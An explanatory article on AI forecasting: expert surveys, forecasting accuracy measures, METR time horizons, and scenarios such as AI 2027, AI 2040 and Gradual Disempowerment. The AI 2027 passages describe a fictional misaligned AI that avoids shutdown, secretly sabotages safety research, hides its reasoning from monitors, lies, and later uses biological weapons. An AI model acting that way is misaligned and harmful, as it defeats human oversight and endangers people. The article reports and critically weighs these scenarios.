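# What AI researchers, forecasters and industry leaders expect of AI over the coming decades, and how far to trust them

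## Kinds of claims about AI's future and who makes them

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting is the attempt to predict what AI systems will be able to do, when, and how they will affect people. Researchers have made such predictions since the field began in the 1950s, at first mostly as individuals. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has used its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) to ask thousands of AI researchers when machines will match human workers and whether the result will be good or bad. Panels of experienced forecasters answer similar questions, and the heads of AI companies and chip makers give their own dates.

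A phrase such as "human-level AI by 2030" might be the speaker's honest forecast, the premise of a story, part of a company's plan or a sales pitch. The term "human-level" also has no fixed meaning.

### Forecasts, scenarios, targets and promises

Suppose the event in question is that a robot wires a new house without human help. Four invented people talk about it:

- A forecaster: "I put 30% on a robot wiring a new house by itself, and the work passing an ordinary electrical inspection, before the end of 2035."
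- A scenario writer: "In 2031 a shortage of electricians pushes Texan builders into leasing wiring robots. Insurers refuse to cover the houses, then give in, and by 2035 hardly anyone is training as an electrician."
- A company's chief engineer: "We aim to have a robot wiring whole houses by the end of 2032."
- The same company's chief executive, on stage: "Soon nobody will ever wait for an electrician again."

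Only the forecaster has given an event, a test for whether it has happened, a date and a probability, so anyone can check the forecast later. A single outcome can't refute a 30% forecast, because events with a 30% chance happen fairly often, so judging the forecaster requires many such forecasts.

A scenario is a coherent story of how things might go, and it doesn't need a probability attached. Adding detail makes the story more vivid but less likely. If the leasing boom has a 30% chance, the insurers' surrender a 50% chance given the boom, and the collapse in training a 40% chance given both, the whole story has a 6% chance. Such a story can still be useful. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that defence planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without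 first agreeing on how probable they are.

The engineer's target states an intention. Companies set targets partly to organise their own staff, and may set one they expect to miss. One real target comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which is working toward a model that can do AI research by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. To turn a target into a forecast, someone has to estimate how likely the company is to meet it. The chief executive's promise can't be turned into a forecast because "soon" sets no deadline.

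Claims about AI's future often belong to more than one kind. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group called the AI Futures Project published in 2025, included a chart projecting how long a task AI systems would be able to complete by given dates. Readers can fairly judge the chart as a forecast even if they treat the plot as a story. The writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that the chart's projections were far too high, though he noted that the group had since updated its numbers.

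### Who makes the claims

For ESPAI, AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at the field's leading conferences and journals. The survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. These people know the technology from the inside, but that may not make them good at predicting when it will advance. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the full account of the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack general forecasting skill.

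Superforecasters earned the name through high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions, and few of them specialise in AI. They answer alongside specialists in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a round from spring 2026 in which experts, superforecasters and members of the public were all asked when an AI model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The group medians ran from 2028 to 2037. Everyone saw the same wording, so different definitions can't explain the spread. In the same institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, experts and superforecasters spent months in structured debate about risks to humanity, and Sarma and colleagues recount that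 the two groups still disagreed widely about AI afterwards.

Chip makers and AI executives include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose processors are used to train many of the largest AI systems. They know things that outsiders, including university researchers who answer surveys, don't. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated Anthropic and found it was using several unreleased models whose training had ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express. But executives also have products to sell and investors to persuade. They don't all agree, either. In 2026 Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown, and Huang disagreed.

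Scenario writers are the smallest group. They include the AI Futures Project and analysts who write exercises for officials to play through. The groups overlap. Company employees publish at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its survey respondents, and the AI Futures Project publishes forecasts as well as scenarios.

### HLMI, FAOL and AGI

The ESPAI questionnaire defines machines matching people in two ways. In the wording Grace and colleagues print, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more ..." than people do.

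Both bars are very high. "Every task" includes house wiring and surgery as well as office work, and a robot that does wiring well but costs more than an electrician doesn't count. Respondents may ignore tasks where being human is the point, such as sitting on a jury. They are also told to think of "feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI could exist while nearly everybody still had a job.

Later writers misstate these definitions. Sarma and colleagues, who disclose that language models drafted most of their text, describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the instruction rules out. In one passage they also define HLMI as the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom and is a much lower standard.

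The 2023 ESPAI respondents placed an even chance of FAOL about 70 years later than an even chance of HLMI, even though the two definitions look like nearly the same event. If machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation they could not do. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the forecasts differ so much.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser label, and each speaker fills it differently. Imagine a program that does every job people do at a keyboard, better than the best professionals and for less money. It has no body, it gets round a poor long-term memory by keeping notes, and its maker is still testing it in-house. Is it AGI? Sarma and colleagues collect several definitions that give different answers:

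- OpenAI's charter speaks of systems that do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. The program might pass, depending on whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages.
- Some forecasters use "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which must match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. The program passes.
- Dan Hendrycks and co-authors compare AI systems with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, and gave OpenAI's GPT-4 27% and its successor GPT-5 57%. Memory is one of the ten, so the program could fall short.
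- "Transformative AI" must change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The program hasn't left the building, so it fails.

It also fails as HLMI, at the first light switch.

Some definitions concern what a system can do, others how widely people use it, and others its effect on the economy. These milestones can come decades apart. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch), so that lag may be a poor guide to AI. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

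### Reading the probabilities

Respondents to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, to future AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked, while the mean is their average, which a few very high answers can pull up. For example, if five people answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.2%. A headline that gives only the mean makes the typical researcher sound more worried than she is, but the median alone leaves out the worried minority.

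Dates are hard to average, because a single answer of "never" leaves the mean undefined. Grace and her co-authors therefore fit a probability curve to each respondent's answers, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. They calculated their 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) this way. People often misread it as meaning that half of AI researchers expect HLMI by 2047.

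A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another is true. ESPAI has several. The HLMI timing question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, so a respondent who fears a world war has to set that fear aside. For the question on HLMI's overall impact they assume that HLMI will exist at some point. The extinction question above carries no such assumption. To get from a conditional probability to an unconditional one, weight each case by its own chance:

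$$P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A) + P(B \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose someone thinks HLMI has a 60% chance of arriving this century, and puts the chance of disaster at 10% if it arrives and 1% if it doesn't. Her overall probability of disaster is $0.10 \times 0.60 + 0.01 \times 0.40 = 0.064$, or 6.4%. A newspaper that reports her 10% without the condition overstates that probability by more than half.

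Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely will happen. Calibration is valuable but limited. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days and forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards calibration and informativeness together. For $N$ yes-or-no questions, with $p_i$ the stated probability and $o_i$ equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the usual form is

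$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's original version gives twice these values.) If a forecaster gives four events probabilities of 90%, 70%, 20% and 40%, and all but the third happen, the squared errors are 0.01, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.125. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25. So would someone who said 100%, 100%, 0% and 0%, despite being right three times out of four, because the one wrong forecast has a squared error of 1.

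A forecaster minimizes her expected penalty under this rule by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is $q$ but reports $p$, her expected penalty is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which simplifies to $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The second term doesn't depend on her report, and the first is zero only when $p = q$. Scoring rules with this property are called proper.

Measuring forecasters' accuracy requires questions with known answers, and there are none yet for AGI. The forecasting site Metaculus has a good calibration record on questions already settled, but Sarma and colleagues caution that skill on short-range questions may not carry over to something that has never happened.

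### Where AI stands in late 2026

The most quoted measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR's staff estimate how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fit a curve relating task length to an AI system's chance of success (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The horizon is usually the task length at which that chance is 50%. It was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), though METR's interval for the last estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. When researchers answered ESPAI in October 2023, the systems they were looking at therefore had horizons of about four minutes. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*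 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

The week-long figure overstates what models can do on tasks without checkable answers. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents inside the company completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves in October, up from 23% in March. Naam calculates that requiring 80% success on such in-house work reduces the task length they can manage to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.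 The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible assignments, so it is imprecise, but the gap between benchmark and workplace performance is far too large for that adjustment to close.

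## Scenarios of beneficial and harmful outcomes

AI agents already do part of the research at the companies that build them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story about what might happen if that part kept growing. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month until its systems outperform people at every kind of mental work. Some other writers expect AI to spread slowly through hospitals and offices, and others expect people to lose their say over institutions gradually, with no identifiable moment when it happens.

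### AI 2027 and its two endings

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his four co-authors built the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, then scrapped it and started over many times. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and took comments from more than 100 people. They still admit that "much of this is guesswork."

The plot depends on a feedback loop in which OpenBrain trains AI systems to do AI research, and those systems help it build better ones. AI 2027 measures the effect with a progress multiplier, the number of weeks of ordinary human progress in algorithms that the company makes in one week. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. In March 2027 a system called Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder, able to do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs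 200,000 copies, equivalent in the scenario to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. The multiplier still only reaches 4, because the company has to run experiments and has limited computing power. It reaches 10 in June and about 50 in September, when Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. Superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives in December.

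The multiplier applies only to progress in algorithms. The other half of normal AI progress comes from more computing power, which grows no faster than before, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times as fast.

Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers didn't intend. OpenBrain mostly trains it to succeed at difficult tasks. Graders also reward honesty, but outside fields with checkable answers, they can't tell an honest claim from a convincing one. Training leaves Agent-4 inclined to continue its research, gain influence and avoid shutdown. Its overseers can't read its reasoning because the models have used long strings of numbers instead of English since March. Then Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety problems, which suggests Agent-4 had been secretly sabotaging that work. The evidence is circumstantial,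 and a Chinese company that got started with stolen OpenBrain software is two months behind. In October 2027, a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4. The successor wins over politicians with ordinary lobbying and very good advice, and by the end of 2028 its factories make a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace that replaces both with a single system, which inherits their goals. Most diseases can be cured and poverty has ended. In mid-2030 the new system, which needs the land, releases biological weapons in the major cities and kills nearly everyone.

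In the slowdown ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. Researchers cut the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, question the copies separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. They shut Agent-4 down and build a replacement that reasons in readable English but has a multiplier of 20, compared with Agent-4's 70. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President gives the company most of its American rivals' computing power, raising its share of the world's supply from 20% to 50%. Humanity survives, and ten to twenty executives and officials control the most powerful technology in existence.

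The authors wrote the race ending first, as the one that seemed most plausible, so the even split of the votes doesn't mean they thought the endings equally likely. They then wrote the other ending by asking what would be most likely to keep humans in control, but they didn't recommend it. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 sequel, sums up the earlier prediction as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

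The dates in *AI 2027* are less firm than its title implies. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were later. One co-author, Eli Lifland, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder alone. *AI 2027* also warns that its forecasts are less well grounded after 2026, and that progress in 2027 could plausibly be five times slower or faster than it describes.

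### AI 2040 and a negotiated delay

The sequel, by contrast, recommends "Plan A" without expecting governments to adopt it. Its later chapters amount to a conditional forecast of what would happen if they did. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the plan.

ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese trade-press summary, describes the scenario step by step. In 2029 the United States and China agree to pause the development of new models but keep using existing ones. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium that makes AI research public and spreads computing power around the world. Its members cap AI at the level of top human experts through 2035, by which time AI and robots do about 85% of all work, the economy doubles every year, and each American receives a dividend of around $1 million a year. They keep the cap until 2039 while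 researchers learn to train honest AI and to verify that they have succeeded. From 2040 the consortium lets superintelligence develop, and people gradually hand over control of infrastructure and even the military to it.

Paying the dividend to roughly 340 million Americans would cost about $340 trillion a year, more than ten times what the US economy now produces. That gives an idea of how much growth the scenario assumes.

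Several objections concern whether the deal could hold. Semafor's *View* column compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. One reader of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* argued online that limits on large data centres would fail if somebody published an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware. An author replied that the plan also includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. The reader wanted much more, including penalties for sharing discoveries. Another participant pointed out a weakness in that remedy: if only Washington and Beijing knew of such an algorithm, each could run it in secret.

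The authors list four alternative plans, including a much longer halt. In the discussion, Kokotajlo accepted that the halt might be better than Plan A.

### Slow diffusion and gradual loss of influence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise of a sudden leap. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades and stayed under human control. They distinguish inventing a method from the later stages of building products, putting them to first use and spreading them through the economy, and argue that faster invention does little to speed up those stages. A hospital has to test a diagnostic tool, retrain its staff and settle who is liable when the tool fails. It has good reason to take its time. For example, one widely used American program for detecting sepsis missed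 about two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it against real patients.

On this view the economic effects take decades, and more and more human work consists of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. Narayanan and Kapoor expect harms, including accidents, criminal misuse, lost jobs, inequality and damage to democracy. But they think societies can handle these as they have handled the harms of earlier technologies. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because such attempts would concentrate the power that people fear.

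Slow adoption by cautious hospitals and other users would delay the new drugs and robot factories in *AI 2027*, but it wouldn't slow the research at OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company. The fastest progress happens inside OpenBrain, which writes and tests research software for its own use. A sceptic therefore also needs a reason to expect limits on the research.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, grants that AI systems can already improve parts of themselves. AlphaZero taught itself chess within a framework that people had designed, and AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train its own underlying model. But he argues that neither comes close to a process that sustains itself without human help. He compares the problem to creating life in the laboratory, where chemists have made many of the components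 but still can't get them to keep one another going. He also doubts that a machine optimising a fixed target could invent something like calculus, since nobody could have written down the target in advance.

His argument is strongest against the last months of *AI 2027*, when Agent-4 designs a successor on what may be wholly new principles. It is weaker against the earlier months, because raising the multiplier from 1.5 to 4 takes a lot of coding but no new idea on the order of calculus. The lack of a demonstration so far also can't show that something is impossible, particularly when companies have had capable research agents for only about a year.

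*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a bad outcome that requires neither a sudden leap in AI capabilities nor a scheming AI. The paper starts from the observation that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. That dependence weakens as AI does more of this work at lower cost. Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it, because a firm that keeps slower, more expensive humans loses business to one that doesn't.

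The losses then reinforce each other. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some oil states. AI-reliant companies lobby for laws that suit them, and AI-made media shape what voters want. Eventually people can't regain control of these institutions, and might struggle to secure even their basic needs. Kulveit and his co-authors give no date for this.

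People could live off shares or public payments instead of wages, and use their votes to protect that income, only as long as whoever controls the state respected their property and voting rights. Plan A has the same problem. An American receiving a million dollars a year in 2035 would be very rich, but if the payments stopped, she would have much less leverage from striking because AI would be doing 85% of the work.

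### Official ranges to 2030

Governments and international bodies have been more guarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February 2026, says that progress to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, perhaps for lack of data or electricity. It considers it equally plausible that progress will continue steadily, or accelerate sharply if AI begins to speed up AI research. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has set out four scenarios for the same period, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

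Unlike the other scenarios, these give ranges of capability and don't describe a series of events or how it ends. They also go out of date quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that the first edition of the safety report, from January 2025, needed two updates that year. METR's latest results don't look like a stall or a slowdown so far, although 2030 is several years away.

### What separates the good endings from the bad

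Cures and rising incomes appear in nearly all these scenarios, including the race ending, in which almost everybody dies. In that ending, 2029 looks like the best year in human history, and someone living through it couldn't tell from medical advances or the stock market which ending they were in. Job losses and concentrated power are just as common, and they also appear in the hopeful scenarios.

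The two endings of *AI 2027* are close to a controlled comparison. They share the same company, AI and Chinese rival up to October 2027, then differ in whether people act on ambiguous evidence that they are losing control. Both endings have a small group at the top. Plan A differs from the slowdown ending mainly in that dozens of companies in many countries hold the technology, and their research is open to all.

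The speed of AI development affects the outcome because it determines how long people have to notice and fix mistakes. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of both scenarios, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year." More time helps only if people use it. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) recounts an informal poll that Kokotajlo took at a talk to about 100 people. The typical answer was that a company which had fully automated its AI research would be about three months ahead of its rivals, and would give up a third of that lead, about one month, for safety. The poll is weak evidence, but some 40% of the audience came from leading AI companies.

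Slow adoption also gives courts, regulators and workers years to adjust, but it makes patients wait years for treatments that already exist. In the scenario that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, the extra time may not help at all, because no single step looks alarming enough to make anyone act.

### How much a detailed story can support

Each added event made the story of the wiring robots less likely, and longer stories suffer more. If a story has eight steps, each with an 80% chance, and the steps are independent, the chance that all eight happen is

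$$0.8^8 \approx 0.17$$

or about 17%. A reader who finds every step convincing may come away convinced of the whole, when it is in fact more likely than not to go wrong somewhere. The steps don't have to be independent for the multiplication to work, provided that each probability takes the earlier steps as given.

The usual reply is that the exact route doesn't matter. In a September 2026 story carried by Scripps News, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said he worries about an AI capable enough to find routes that people haven't thought of, so refuting one route doesn't reassure him. Similarly, a chess player can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves.

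The race ending makes a good test of both arguments. Take the outcome to be that AI systems seize control from humans by about 2030. The story gets there through eight main steps:

| Step in the race ending | Date | Could something else play the same part? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI codes better than the best engineers | March 2027 | Hardly, by 2030 |
| A successor beats all human AI researchers and speeds up progress about fiftyfold | September 2027 | Hardly, by 2030 |
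| The AI's goals differ from those its makers intended | September 2027 | No |
| Its makers keep using it despite the warning signs | October 2027 | No |
| China steals an advanced model | February 2027 | Yes: any close rival creates the same pressure |
| Models stop reasoning in readable English | March 2027 | Mostly |
| The American and Chinese AIs strike a bargain | 2029 | Yes: one of them could simply win |
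| The AI uses biological weapons | 2030 | Yes |

If each step has an 80% chance, the full story has a 17% chance. Now suppose that the last four steps in the table have so many substitutes that one or another is certain to work. Only the first four steps then count, and the chance rises to $0.8^4$, or 41%. On these invented numbers, accepting the reply more than doubles the probability, but adding more routes can't raise it above 41%, because every route has to pass through the first four steps.

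Kokotajlo and his co-authors suggest that if AI models don't switch to reasoning in strings of numbers, they might reason in an efficient artificial language or learn to write English that merely looks innocent to their monitors. But they concede that AI systems might still be thinking in mostly honest English when they automate research, which would make the story "importantly different and more optimistic."

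The table also shows which criticisms matter most. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told the same reporters that making a pathogen is like building Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece brings down the whole model. He may well be right, but his objection applies to a replaceable step. Klainerman's doubts matter more because they concern the second step, which is essential. Someone who shares those doubts and gives that step a 5% chance, and each of the other three essential steps 80%, would put the chance of the outcome at less than 3%. The Qubit article estimates a 10–30% chance that misaligned AI will literally drive humanity extinct, a figure that a reader could reach through fairly modest disagreements over the same four steps.

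Removing the 2030 deadline changes the calculation again. Ordinary human research might reach the same capabilities more slowly, so the first two steps would also have alternatives. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require most of the steps in the table, because no AI has to outperform every researcher or hide its goals. It therefore adds meaningfully to the total risk, while a version of *AI 2027* with a different weapon would add very little.

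Good outcomes, like disasters, could come about in many ways. Progress might stall, companies might find that training AI to be honest is easier than they feared, or a small accident might frighten governments into acting in time. Plan A also depends on a long chain of steps, each of which could fail, though some have substitutes.

Another problem with Soares' position is that if no particular route matters, the failure of one route can't count against him. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected in the Scripps News story that scientific claims have to be open to disproof, "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments." But people can check the essential steps one at a time. For example, they can check whether AI systems are speeding up AI research and whether the systems' written reasoning matches what they do.

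Agreement between scenarios is weaker evidence than it looks, because one may draw on another. The European think tank CFG developed its scenarios through a systematic process with structured feedback from outside experts, but it also consulted existing projects, including *AI 2027*. If two scenarios both feature a race with China, the second team may have got the idea from the first. Even a vivid, well-researched scenario shows at most that its writers could find no fault in the path it describes. *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*, a 2025 column in The Star, likens *AI 2027* to carefully researched science fiction and distinguishes it from manifestos such as the one by Anthropic's chief executive.

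In April 2026 Sarma and colleagues examined how governments could use such work and found the methods immature. No independent group regularly tests the influential models behind AI forecasts, as specialists do for climate or economic models. The tests that feed those models often stop being useful within two years, because AI systems reach the top scores or have seen the questions in training. The forecasters also come from a narrow range of fields, with too few historians of technology and econometricians. Bare probabilities are of little use to governments, because a minister who knows that a disaster has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a particular treaty would lower it to 10%. Sarma and colleagues would prefer conditional questions about how the outlook changes under different policies, which is roughly what Plan A attempts in narrative form.

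Their own review has the same kind of gap. They largely assume that investment and progress will continue, and they call a new AI slump plausible but don't develop that case.

They suggest that planners pick observable triggers in advance. One is an AI system that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and another is AI doing more than half of AI research. Either should make officials rethink any plan that assumes slow progress. If the current doubling time holds, the length of tasks the best models can complete on METR's tests will go from one working week to two around March 2027. But those tasks have checkable answers, while clients often change their requirements partway through real software projects.

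## When AI researchers expect machines to match human work

The dates in *AI 2027* came from five authors. AI Impacts has asked thousands of researchers about the same kind of milestone, and their collective dates are later. In the latest round of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the date by which they gave a 50% chance was 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and 2098 for full automation of labour (FAOL), which covers every occupation. The two milestones are so similar that the 56-year gap is a good reason not to take either date at face value.

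### Polls before ESPAI

Donald Michie, a British computer scientist, published an early poll of researchers about machine intelligence in 1973. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ran theirs in 2012 and 2013. They reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the median respondent saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Their definition of HLMI was much looser than the one used in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), so their date should be earlier.

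Their respondents were also unusual. Of the 170 people who answered, 72 came from a conference on artificial general intelligence and only 29 from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). People who choose to work on general intelligence may be inclined to expect it early.

The first ESPAI round, in 2016, produced a later date than Müller and Bostrom's survey, so the record does not show the consistent shift toward earlier dates that Sarma and colleagues describe from that survey onward. Because the 2016 round also set a harder test and drew on different people, nobody can tell from the two results whether opinion had moved.

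### The four rounds of ESPAI

Comparisons within ESPAI are safer because AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical since 2016, as Grace explains in *FAQ* (2025). In the first two rounds, AI Impacts wrote to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In the last two rounds, it added people who had published at four other venues.

| Round | When researchers answered | Responses analysed | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
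|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations that year and got 2,052 replies, then removed the people it had invited by mistake. The earlier dates come from Grace and colleagues. Other accounts differ slightly. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the original paper on the first round, put FAOL 122 years away, or about 2138, and Portfolio gives 2059 as the 2022 survey's HLMI date.

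Before 2022, researchers showed little sign of bringing their dates forward. Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date barely moved, and the FAOL date moved 28 years later. Another team surveyed machine-learning researchers in late 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that they collectively gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Those who had also answered in 2016 moved their collective date from 2062 to 2076, but there were too few of them for the change to be statistically significant.

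Then, in the fourteen months between the second and third rounds, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT in that time. AI Impacts had also widened its pool of invited researchers, but the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58% of the total, held very similar opinions to the full sample. Grace and colleagues tested the change among respondents who had answered the same form of the question. If opinion hadn't really moved, a difference this large would appear about once in 10,000 tries for HLMI and about five times in 1,000 for FAOL.

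Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less. AI Impacts also asks when AI will be able to do particular things, such as folding laundry or building a payment-processing website. Respondents estimate when one of the best-resourced labs could manage the task within a year if it chose to. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, the dates moved one year earlier on average, though 11 of them moved later. Between 2016 and 2023, the date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, while the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks from the first round moved later. Respondents expected most of the tasks within a decade, which left little room for the dates to move earlier but doesn't explain why so many moved later when the date for HLMI did the opposite.

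Researchers gave the most recent answers in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish them until September 2026. GPT-5 came out eight months after they answered, and the best models' time horizons have grown more than tenfold since then. In the 2023 survey, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier after one eventful year, so a new survey could give quite different answers.

In a small poll from October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. This is a far easier test than HLMI, since the system needn't do physical work or cost less than a human worker. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and another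 19.4% in three to five years. But 52.4% also thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least some of the people who expect it soon must expect the breakthrough soon as well.

Sarma and colleagues raise a more awkward possibility, that the forecasts may reflect a habit. Stuart Armstrong and co-authors argued in 2014 that forecasters habitually place AGI some 15 to 25 years away, whatever the year. If ESPAI respondents had kept HLMI a fixed number of years away, their date would have moved eight years later between 2016 and 2024. Instead it moved 19 years earlier, and the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. The habit can't explain that fall, but the wait is now within the habitual range, so the next few surveys will be a better test. If researchers in 2030 say 2048, they will again be putting HLMI 18 years away, which would fit the habit.

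The typical respondent expects events after HLMI to unfold more slowly than in *AI 2027*, where superintelligence arrives nine months after the first superhuman coder. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. AI Impacts also presented the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent thought this argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct.

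### How the answers become a date

AI Impacts asks its timing questions in two forms. It asks half the respondents in how many years there will be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI, and the other half how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person sees only one form throughout the survey. Both forms give the researchers three points per person, each pairing a year with a probability.

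They then fit a curve through each person's three points, using a family of curves called gamma distributions. These start at zero today and climb toward 100%. One parameter sets the shape of the climb and another sets how long it takes. Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 30 and 90% within 100. The simplest gamma curve, which assumes the same chance of arrival in every year until HLMI arrives, fits these answers well:

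$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-t/43.3}$$

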